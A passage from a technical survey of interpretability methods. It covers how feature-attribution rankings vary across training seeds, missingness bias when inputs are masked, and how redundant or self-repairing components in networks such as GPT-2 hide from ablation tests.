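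The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. An investigator trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from noise. In one simulation, this cut the flip rate from 16–19% to about 4%. The perimeter and area pair still flipped 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. The rate was zero with 50, but this is expected because the average then included every available model. The paper's formula requires about 120 models.

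### Proxies and fairness audits

Caraker and colleagues argue that the result of a fairness audit can depend on which training run produced the model. Suppose postcode is a proxy for race, income is correlated with postcode, and the two are about equally important. An auditor flags a lender's model if postcode ranks above income. This happens in about half of training runs, so two auditors who examine separately trained models will disagree about half the time. In a simulation of loan decisions, the main reason for rejection changed for 43% of rejected applicants depending on which of 25 models was used.

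The random seed changes an audit's result by changing the model, so Caraker and colleagues go too far when they infer that the outcome depends on the seed and not on how much the model actually relies on the protected attribute. They define a faithful ranking as one that reflects the model it came from, so an auditor who finds that $f = x_1$ relies on $x_1$ and that $f = x_2$ relies on $x_2$ is right both times. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a fixed model has a fixed ranking and that problems start when people retrain or compare models.

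So the theorem is a good reason not to apply an audit's result to a retrained model, or publish "the most important predictor" of a disease from a single training run, but a poor reason to distrust a finding about the model a lender is using now. Averaging scores across retrained versions can even mislead about the lender's model. If that model relies on postcode alone but half of the retrained versions rely on income, the average shows a tie. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging for audits, but for debugging a deployed model they advise reporting its own scores with a warning about instability.

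### Asking a narrower question

One reply to the sceptics is that their theorems are unsurprising, because any summary loses information. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and nobody should expect to reconstruct its behaviour from ten numbers.

Bilodeau and colleagues address this reply, and it doesn't refute their result, because it matters which information is lost. A gradient is as short as a list of SHAP scores, yet it shows whether a small rise in income would raise the loan score. SHAP scores lose that information, which is one of the things people consult them for.

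The better reply is to expect less of attribution scores. Even a SHAP score supports some conclusions. If a feature's exact marginal SHAP score isn't zero, the model must use that feature for at least some inputs, because unused features always score zero. Many questions can also be answered without a score. To find out whether a £10,000 raise would help, the applicant can ask the lender to run the model with an income of £70,000.

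Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar, defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for it. They report that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. Kumar and colleagues had also asked for specific, testable questions, such as whether a model's accuracy would improve if a certain feature were left out.

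One run is enough to show what a single replacement does to the output, but conclusions about a range of inputs take more runs and are statistical. Suppose the model's output drops in 5% of the region around an input. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen points all miss that part is $0.95^n$, which takes 59 runs to fall below 5%. If the output drops in only 0.1% of the region, the same standard takes about 3,000 runs, and an investigator who found nothing in 59 could easily have missed the drop.

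An auditor also has to choose which questions to ask about a model. With hundreds of features, nobody can test every change to every combination, and attribution scores may still help to decide where to look. Kumar and colleagues accept that the scores might inform an investigation without directly answering its question. If "postcode" has a high score, the auditor can change the postcode in a few thousand applications and count how many decisions change.

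## Whether a masked input is a fair test of the model

A lender's model has processed many postcodes like an altered one, but a photograph with a black square in the middle is a much less ordinary input. The network may respond to the square itself as well as to the loss of what it hides, as with the grey square over the Pomeranian's face, and a leave-one-out effect includes both responses. The response to the square is missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's outputs caused by how an investigator removes features rather than by the loss of their content.

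### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how large this shift can be. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, divided each into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and removed more and more of them. They compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel, so they blacked out the removed patches. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a separate token that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues left out the tokens of the removed patches.

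When half the patches were removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few categories unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which scattered black squares resemble. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the categories. For a picture of a flatworm with various patches missing, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

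Lost content explains little of the change in the model's answers. ResNet-50 changed its answers quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. When a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of its new answers were unrelated in meaning to the old ones. Someone who can see only part of a flatworm might guess a sea slug but has no reason to guess a crossword. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, random colours or coloured noise had much the same effect as black. Blurring did less harm, but it also left much of the content in place, since people could still roughly recognise pictures that were blurred all over.

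The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S, as they had for ResNet-50. ViT-S still did much better, and dropping tokens improved it further, so a good part of the advantage comes from the transformer rather than from how they removed patches.

This matters for attribution methods that rely on masking, such as LIME. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different mask colours and compared the top-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations of the same prediction agreed barely more than random ones. Explanations for ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because they masked patches by dropping the tokens, which involves no colour.

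They also ran a common check on explanations, in which they removed the $k$ patches that an explanation ranked highest and recorded whether the model's answer changed. With a better explanation, the answer should change after fewer patches are removed. They tested four rankings on each network: LIME's explanation of that network, LIME's explanation of a twin trained from a different random start, LIME's explanation of the other network, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed the answers at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation did best and its twin's came second, while the other two rankings changed few answers.

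The ResNet-50 result could mean that either LIME's explanations or the check used to evaluate them was worthless, since both depend on black patches. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, its own explanation scored best. But retraining fixed both the explanations and the check, so this doesn't show which was at fault.

### Putting a number on the bias

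Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without masking. Let $p_c$ be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of randomly masked inputs that it assigns to $c$. The bias is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

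$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The bias is zero when the model assigns the same share of inputs to each class with and without masking. Suppose a classifier calls half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", and masking changes these shares to 20% and 80%. The bias is then $0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.19. If the model's answers on the intact inputs are spread evenly over $K$ classes, the formula reduces to $\ln K$ minus the entropy of its answers on the masked inputs, which measures how evenly those answers are spread. Jain and colleagues reported this entropy.

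The measure can be too low or too high. If masking reversed every prediction, the shares of "tumour" and "healthy" would stay at one half and the bias would be zero. And a mask that covers the tumour ought to make "healthy" more likely, so some of the 0.19 could be a proper response to lost content. Sridhar and colleagues dealt with the second problem by leaving the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, unmasked. Their classifier still shifted towards "healthy". In one scan, masking irrelevant patches flipped the diagnosis although the tumour was still visible.

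### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared five fillings in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They removed patches at random and recorded how much probability the model still gave to its original answer. Patches from other training photographs did badly because, although each was natural in itself, the filled image mixed parts of two pictures. Patches painted in by a diffusion model, a type of image generator, did best.

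A high score of this kind is ambiguous, because a filling can also get one by restoring what the investigator removed. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a dog with its snout masked, where the most likely completion is another snout. Blücher and colleagues have some evidence that this was not the main reason for the diffusion model's success. Its fillings had nearly the same effect on a vision transformer, including its internal activations, as dropping the tokens, which restores nothing. The remaining drawback is computing time, because the generator has to produce a new image for every masked input.

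Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that whatever fills the masked region can look natural to people and still be unlike the training data. They keep the masks but multiply the model's output on each masked image by a score between 0 and 1. An image scores 1 if it resembles the training data at least as closely as the original does, and 0 if it resembles the data no more closely than a fully grey image does. This gives less weight to outputs on the images least like the training data, but it doesn't show what the model would have done with the same content and no mask.

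Dropping tokens is cheap, but it works only for transformers and only for whole patches. For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which makes the network pass over the hidden region at every layer:

1. Set the hidden region to zero, then fill a thin strip along its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that no sharp border appears.
2. Apply the layer as usual.
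3. Count a position in the result as visible if at least one visible value contributed to it.
4. In the network's final averaging step, average over visible positions only.

With half the patches hidden in this way, ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy averaged 58% across all amounts of random removal, compared with 24% when the patches were grey and 18% when they were black. The method needs no retraining, but it involves rewriting every layer, which requires full access to the network.

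The opposite approach is to retrain the model on masked inputs so that masks are ordinary for it. The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It grades an attribution method by blanking out the pixels that the method ranks highest in every image, training a new network on the blanked images and measuring the loss of accuracy. This takes a lot of compute, because the training is repeated five times for each method and each share of pixels. A large loss means the pixels held information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. A small loss is harder to interpret, because if features are fully redundant, accuracy might not fall until the last of them is removed.

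In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) retrain their text-classification networks once rather than for every attribution method. To each training batch they add a copy of every text that keeps the correct label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact text by 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points.

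Retraining also changed what the explanations seemed to show. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search through an ordinary network's inputs could find a small set of words that kept the network's full confidence in its answer. With the retrained network, the best sets from the same search lowered confidence by about 15 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that words that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the masked input is unfamiliar to the network. If so, some of the short, decisive explanations of ordinary networks are products of the masking.

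### Correcting only the output

All of these remedies except the weighting by Qiu and colleagues alter either the input or the network. Sridhar and colleagues propose a much smaller change, called MCal. It leaves the network frozen and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

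where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants. It chooses them so that the adjusted output on each masked input comes as close as possible to the answer the network gave for the intact input. With four classes this means fitting 20 numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no false optima in which the search could get stuck, and in the reported runs it took five seconds or less. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate $W$ and $b$ for each share of missing features.

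MCal was tested on medical data with a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and XGBoost, a program that builds models from decision trees. The table shows the bias, which would ideally be zero. "Built-in omission" means hiding tokens from a transformer's attention layers or using XGBoost's own code for a missing value.

| Data | No remedy | Built-in omission | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
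| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.006 | 0.00002 |

MCal did better than retraining on three of these four datasets, though a single version of MCal for all amounts of masking usually did worse. The second column shows that omission barely helped on X-rays and did slight harm on brain scans, although Jain and colleagues concluded that transformers with dropped tokens avoid missingness bias. Dropping tokens adds nothing strange to an input, but the result may still be unlike anything in the training data.

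MCal's low bias scores are weaker evidence than they look, because fitting MCal comes close to optimising the bias measure itself. At the best choice of $b$, the average adjusted probability of each class equals that class's share of the model's answers on intact inputs in the data used for fitting. A score of zero still isn't guaranteed, because the measure counts answers and doesn't average probabilities. The better evidence is that MCal raised accuracy at every level of masking, and that with MCal, the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest on brain scans came closer to being sufficient for the original answer.

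MCal needs the logits, which companies that sell access to a model don't always provide, and $W$ can overfit when there are many classes because it has so many entries. Sridhar and colleagues also tried MCal on GPT-4o-mini. In an exam question about a drug's side effects, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance after the correction. This makes medical sense, but one example doesn't show that the model relied on the word.

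### Masks that give away what they hide

Even a mask with a neutral colour has an outline. If an investigator cuts a pair of sunglasses out of a photograph along their edges, the hole has the shape of sunglasses. The model may still answer "sunglasses" because of that shape, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that it was relying on the surrounding face.

Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this with a control. They first masked each object along its outline. Then they cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, which keeps the masked area and colour the same but destroys the shape. The less a masking method lets the model use the outline, the lower the model's accuracy should be with the whole mask relative to the broken one. The broken mask also uncovers parts of the object, so the gap for a single method means little. But it uncovers the same parts whichever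 method is used, so the gaps can be compared between methods.

Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the whole mask and the highest with the broken mask, which suggests that black and grey masks revealed the object's shape. This effect was clearest for objects with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks. Colour made it worse, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are usually grey.

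The mask's colour can also mislead in the other direction. Under a black mask, ResNet-50 often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and it mistook a bee-eater for a kite or a vulture. An investigator would see a large drop and underestimate how much the model could infer from the surroundings.

Retraining doesn't reliably fix this. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with many grey patches. It handled grey areas well in general but still seemed to use the mask's outline for classes such as sunglasses. ROAR may even train a network to use the masks, because the blanked pixels are in different places in different images, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that their positions give the retrained network extra cues. An attribution method that correctly outlines each object could then score poorly, because the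 retrained network can recognise the object from the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores connected with how blurry the attribution maps are.

A rectangular mask hides an object's outline but covers more of the picture. To test whether a model needs the sunglasses and not the nose under them, an investigator has to follow the edge of the sunglasses closely, but the shape of such a mask reveals the most about what it covers.

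### Grading attributions by further removal

The Deletion metric removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and which attribution method does best on it can depend on the baseline. Blücher and colleagues ranked several attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 40 combinations of five fillings, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most influential patches first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first.

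Some of these rankings contradict each other. One comparison covered Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer) and saliency (which uses the size of the gradient). When the most influential patches were removed first, Integrated Gradients ranked first of the three with patches from other training photographs as the filling, and last with diffusion fillings. When the least influential patches were removed first, it ranked last with training patches and first with diffusion. Researchers could therefore choose a test that favours the method they prefer.

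Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how fast the output falls when patches disappear at random. Let $M$ be the average output as patches disappear with the most influential first, $L$ the average with the least influential first, and $R$ the average for a random order. A good attribution method has a low $M$ and a high $L$. If the filling confuses the model, $R$ is already low, and $M$ has little room to be lower. If the filling is harmless, $R$ is high and $L$ has little room to be higher. They therefore add the two improvements over random order:

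$$(R - M) + (L - R) = L - M.$$

The random baseline cancels out in this score, and the 40 tests produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of adjacent, low-ranked methods. Shapley values scored 0.47, ahead of 0.33 for removing one patch at a time with the same filling and 0.23 for Integrated Gradients.

Agreement between tests is an improvement, but all 40 tests could share a fault. They all judge an attribution by what happens when patches are removed, which favours methods that calculate their scores the same way. Blücher and colleagues checked part of this by filling the removed patches one way to calculate the Shapley values and another way in the test. The Shapley values' score fell to 0.40 at worst, still above the other methods, so matching fillings are unlikely to explain their advantage. The check doesn't show whether removing patches is the right way to judge an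 attribution.

### Whose behaviour does a corrected test explain?

Several of these remedies change the model being tested. A lender wants to know about the model it uses, and a network retrained on masked inputs is a different one. Jain and colleagues make this objection to ROAR, since a finding about the retrained network might not hold for the original. Hase and colleagues defend retraining but state the objection even more strongly. In their view, when someone replaces features and a given model's confidence falls, the replacement unambiguously caused the fall. The question of what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar is about a different model, trained on different data.

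They reply that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a network that learns to judge single words as positive or negative. An investigator measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token and comparing the outputs. Suppose the network gives "superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask token 0.5, the word's importance is 0.4, but if a network trained from another random start gives the mask token 0.8, the importance is 0.1. Both networks learned the same thing about "superb", and neither learned anything about the mask token, which never occurred in training. The difference in importance therefore comes from the random start, so the score largely doesn't reflect what the model learned.

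The two sides' disagreement about which network to test disappears if the developer trains a network on masked inputs from the start and then deploys that same network. The explanation is then about the deployed model, but the model loses the 0.7 points of accuracy. An auditor who receives a finished model doesn't have this option.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, offer the auditor a copy of the model that stays close to the original. Their method, DiET, alternates between searching for the smallest part of each image that preserves the copy's output and adjusting the copy so that removing the rest of the image has little effect on its output, while still matching the original on intact images. On three image datasets, the copies gave the same answer as the originals at least 99.5% of the time.

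Agreement on intact inputs isn't enough, because two models can agree on nearly all realistic inputs and still rely on different features, as the retrained census network did.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this worry in one experiment. They planted a faint patch of noise in the healthy X-rays of a pneumonia dataset and trained a classifier. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia X-rays, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so the classifier was relying on the patch. The copy's attributions stayed mostly on the patch, although it could have switched to real signs of disease in the lungs. Their overlap with the patch was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best of the other methods tested reached 0.53. This is good evidence that the copy keeps using the original's feature when that feature is strong and planted, but weaker evidence that it does so when features are nearly interchangeable.

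MCal keeps the original network intact, but it changes the question. It uses the network's output on a covered image to estimate which answer the network would give to the uncovered one. If a mask covered the entire image, the logits would be the same for every input, and the best adjusted output would be the overall share of each answer the network gives on intact images. Retraining on masked inputs with their original labels similarly teaches a network to predict the label from whatever remains. Both methods treat removing a feature as no longer knowing its value, which is the position of those who start from the data. The uncorrected output is the right one for an interventionist who wants to know what this model does when someone overwrites these pixels. It is also right if the deployed model will receive inputs with real black patches, from a faulty sensor or a redacted document.

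### Telling lost content from the effect of the mask

An investigator who keeps the original model can separate the two effects by changing one at a time. In the pneumonia example, a grey square over the lower left lung lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.3. The same square over an empty corner of the X-ray removes almost no content. If the probability stays near 0.9, the loss of the lung region probably explains the original drop. If it falls to 0.35, the square itself may explain most of that drop. The comparison isn't exact, because a grey square may look stranger over a lung than over a dark corner.

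An investigator can also remove the same content each time and vary what replaces it. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from texts in five ways and compared the accuracy of ordinary networks. Accuracy was highest when they used a mask token or hid the tokens from the attention layers. Setting the tokens' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more on film reviews. Since the missing words were the same, their loss can't explain that gap. Averaging over likely replacement words, the text version of a conditional fill-in, regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, so a plausible replacement isn't always the least disruptive one.

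Some of the clearest evidence comes from changing the order in which patches are removed. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments with black patches, ResNet-50's average accuracy was 18% when patches were removed at random and 34% when the most relevant were removed first. Removing the most relevant patches first should lower accuracy more, but these patches tend to lie together and form a single dark area, while random removal scatters black squares across the image. With layer masking, the result was as expected, with average accuracy at 58% for random removal and 48% when the most relevant patches were removed first.

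These figures can't be assumed to hold for another model without a new test. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same ResNet-50 design and found that the one with a more modern training procedure confidently gave the right answer even for heavily masked images, although the masks looked equally unnatural to a person in both cases. The newest models in these experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. An auditor can calculate the bias measure for a current model without access to its weights or logits, because the calculation needs only the model's answers to intact and masked inputs.

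## How backup and interacting causes hide from removal tests

A well-chosen mask makes a drop in the output easier to interpret, but it doesn't help when there is no drop. In the worked example, the two copies of the report, $a$ and $b$, each scored zero when removed alone, the same as a feature the model never uses.

A zero like this can arise in two ways. In overdetermination, two or more causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of lightning striking a house during a grease fire, when either alone would have burned the house down. In preemption, one cause produces the effect while an inactive backup would have produced it if the first cause had been absent.

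### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Hall's two rock-throwers can illustrate both. Let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and let $BS$ be 1 if the bottle shatters. If the rocks arrive together, $BS = \max(ST, BT)$, which is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, we need two more variables, $SH$ and $BH$, for whether each rock hits:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT\,(1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

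Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't. (Chockler and Halpern print $BH$ instead of $SH$ on the right of the middle equation, a slip that would make Billy's hit depend on itself.)

If Suzy and Billy both throw, the bottle still shatters when we set either $ST$ or $BT$ to 0, but not when we set both to 0. The results are the same whether Suzy's rock hits first or both rocks hit together, so we can't tell preemption from overdetermination by only removing throws. To do that, we have to hold something between the throws and the bottle fixed, as the Halpern-Pearl definition allows. When Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's doesn't hit, so the actual value of $BH$ is 0. If we hold it there, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. Holding variables at their actual values in this case never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw alone.

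Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, discusses a harder case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, Jane's dose is not part of a cause, because removing Julie's dose alone would save him. But if Mary and Mia each give 99% of a lethal dose in Julie's place, Jane's dose becomes part of a cause, although it is a smaller share of the poison.

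Dyrkolbotn counts a factor as a cause if it would have made a difference once we changed some of the known causes, unless another variable shows that it was blocked (preempted). For Billy, that variable is $BH = 0$, since his rock never hit. No variable shows that Julie's poison blocked Jane's. This seems a sensible default for removal tests too, because a zero effect alone is not evidence that a feature played no part in the output.

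### Redundancy inside networks

Mueller argues that ablation, the removal of a component inside a network, systematically misses redundant causes when researchers ablate one component at a time. In Mueller's example, two neurons feed a third unit whose activity levels off as its input grows. Suppose the third unit's activity is $1 - e^{-3(a_1 + a_2)}$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activities of the two neurons. It is 0.998 when both neurons are at 1, 0.950 when one is at 1 and the other at 0, and 0 when both are at 0. Either neuron alone can produce nearly all of this activity, but removing one lowers it by only about 0.05. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect of at least 0.1 would discard both.

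The two neurons need not do the same thing in general. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, while the third unit predicts the names of countries. If every text in the sample contains both kinds of term, each neuron will seem unnecessary. Mueller therefore recommends more varied data, which would include texts with only one kind. Besides ablating active components, researchers should inject high activations into inactive ones and test at least some combinations. Small networks with known redundancies would help them find out which methods work.

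Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller replies that if networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will keep missing those kinds. The second is that components matter to different degrees, so removing even a redundant one should have a small effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually apply a cut-off, which classes each component as either having an effect or not.

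The second objection is still partly persuasive. Mueller concedes that when several components have the same effect, their effects often add up, so a removal test still detects each one. As of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since found something close to it in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One of their tasks was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They sorted the connections between components with two tests, restoring each connection in an altered run and removing it from a normal run. A connection belonged to an "OR gate" if only restoring it changed the output, to an "AND gate" if only removing it did, and to an "adder" if both did.

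Removing a single connection from an OR gate then had little effect, but this partly follows from how they had picked the connections. Their better evidence is that the connections into an OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while those into an AND gate typically came from components with different functions. An earlier study had assigned these functions, so sorting the connections by gate type could not have produced this pattern by itself. The pattern makes overdetermination likely in this small model but doesn't show how common it is in larger ones.

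*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which removing a single unit changed the model's log-probabilities for the next token by less than 0.001. Such a small change could equally mean that the unit was irrelevant, but the paper attributes it to redundancy because removing a whole block of units did more damage than the single removals would predict. It recommends removing a direction in activation space, which deletes a piece of information from every unit that carries it.

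### Heads that take over

The evidence for preemption is older, dating from 2023, when Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Attention heads move information between words, and three of the model's 144 heads contribute heavily to the output "Mary". Eight others back up these "name movers". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the hand-over to the backups using the margin, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

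Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their original outputs, which is equivalent to holding $BH$ at 0. This took away a further 0.57 of the margin (the match with the earlier 0.57 is a coincidence). The loss from removing the name movers is therefore 0.28 if the backups can respond and about 0.85 if they can't.

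In the bottle equations, simple ablation finds neither the preempting cause nor the backup, since removing Suzy's throw changes nothing. Mueller, by contrast, writes that it finds the preempting cause and misses only the backup. Ablation can find the name movers only because their backups only partly compensate for the loss, and a loss of 0.28 spread over three heads is easy to overlook.

McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 as the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads. The general name is self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a measure from Rushing and Nanda:

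$$\text{change in margin} \approx -\,\text{direct effect of the head} + \text{self-repair}.$$

If a head adds 2 to the margin directly but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.5, self-repair is 1.5, the difference between the two. The paper found that self-repair for one GPT-2 head grew as developers continued to train the model on the same task. The paper suggests that this training may have created more backups, but it did not establish this.

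### Backups or counterweights

The backups were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers, so unlike Billy's rock, they were not idle. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair usually occurs because some later components constantly counteract an earlier signal, and stop doing so when that signal is removed.

Suppose a signal adds 1 to the output directly and also activates a later component that subtracts 0.9. Removing the signal lowers the output by 0.1, which is its true net effect because the two contributions nearly cancel. The output could also fall by only 0.1 if removing the signal activated a backup that replaced most of its contribution. In that case, 0.1 would understate what the signal had been contributing. Interpreting the small change therefore requires knowing how later components respond to the removal.

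Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the neurons carry the signal of the opposite statement. Their claim is that a later unit's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line,

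$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

and that a negative slope $\gamma$ marks a counterweight. A backup that switches on would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses also predicted those at two intermediate doses fairly well. The units came from a list of units chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the name task on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

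This opposition also occurs when nothing is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to a model's running state. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. This supports the idea that those models have components that counteract others during normal operation, but GPT-2, where the best-known backup heads were found, did not show the pattern.

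The rise from 0.57 to 1.68 doesn't show whether the backups in GPT-2 respond gradually or switch on suddenly, because two measurements fit either pattern. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups responded more strongly when more of the name movers were removed. That looks more like a gradual response, though several backups switching on at different points could produce it too.

### Removing and adding

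Whichever reading is right, an investigator has to test features together to find such effects. The basic measure needs four runs. For features $i$ and $j$, with a set $S$ of other features in place, their interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

With everything else in place, the interaction between the two copies of the report is $3 - 3 - 3 + 2 = -1$. The negative sign means that each copy can stand in for the other. With the $d = 1$ baseline, the interaction between the witness statement and the missing retraction is $3 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 2$, which is positive because neither has an effect without the other.

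*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching inherently involves an interaction term. The effect of removing a component from a normal run equals the effect of adding it to an altered run, plus the interaction between that component and the paths that bypass it. For backup heads this interaction is negative, which is why removing them has so little effect.

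One remedy that takes little computation is therefore to add features to the baseline as well as remove them from the full input. The table shows the results of both tests for the worked example, using the baseline with $d = 1$.

| Feature | Effect of removing it from the full input | Effect of adding it to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| d = 0 | 2 | 0 |

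Each test misses two of the four features, but together they find them all. The choice of test can matter just as much in real networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both tests. On a verb-agreement task whose paired prompts differed by one word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the paired prompts were less similar, the correlation was 0.15.

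Removing a feature from the full input and adding it to an empty one can both fail to reveal a backup. Suppose $f = \max(a, bc)$ and all three features are 1. Removing $b$ changes nothing because $a$ is still present, and adding $b$ to an empty input changes nothing because $c$ is missing. The same is true of $c$. The backup shows up only in a test where $a$ is absent and $b$ and $c$ are both present.

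### Removing groups

Testing every combination of features would find a hidden cause, but 20 features have 1,048,576 subsets. Testing only pairs takes 190 further runs and is enough to reveal the two copies in the worked example. But if the file held a third copy, removing any two would again leave the output unchanged.

A larger group doesn't always have a larger effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the margin less than replacing only the 26 heads of the known name circuit did. A group's effect can therefore be small even when its members have large opposing effects.

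Another approach is to remove something first and then see which features become more important. Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with and without the name movers. Ranking heads by the increase in effect separated the eight known backups from the others with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the compared methods that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Across several mechanisms, however, the increase agreed only weakly with how much repair each head performed (average rank agreement of 0.12).

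In the worked example, removing $a$ raises the effect of $b$ from 0 to 1 and leaves the effect of $c$ at 2, which identifies $b$ as the stand-in. This test takes only two extra runs per candidate, but the investigator must already have a reason to remove $a$. Incomplete compensation can provide a clue, as it did for the name movers, but complete redundancy provides none.

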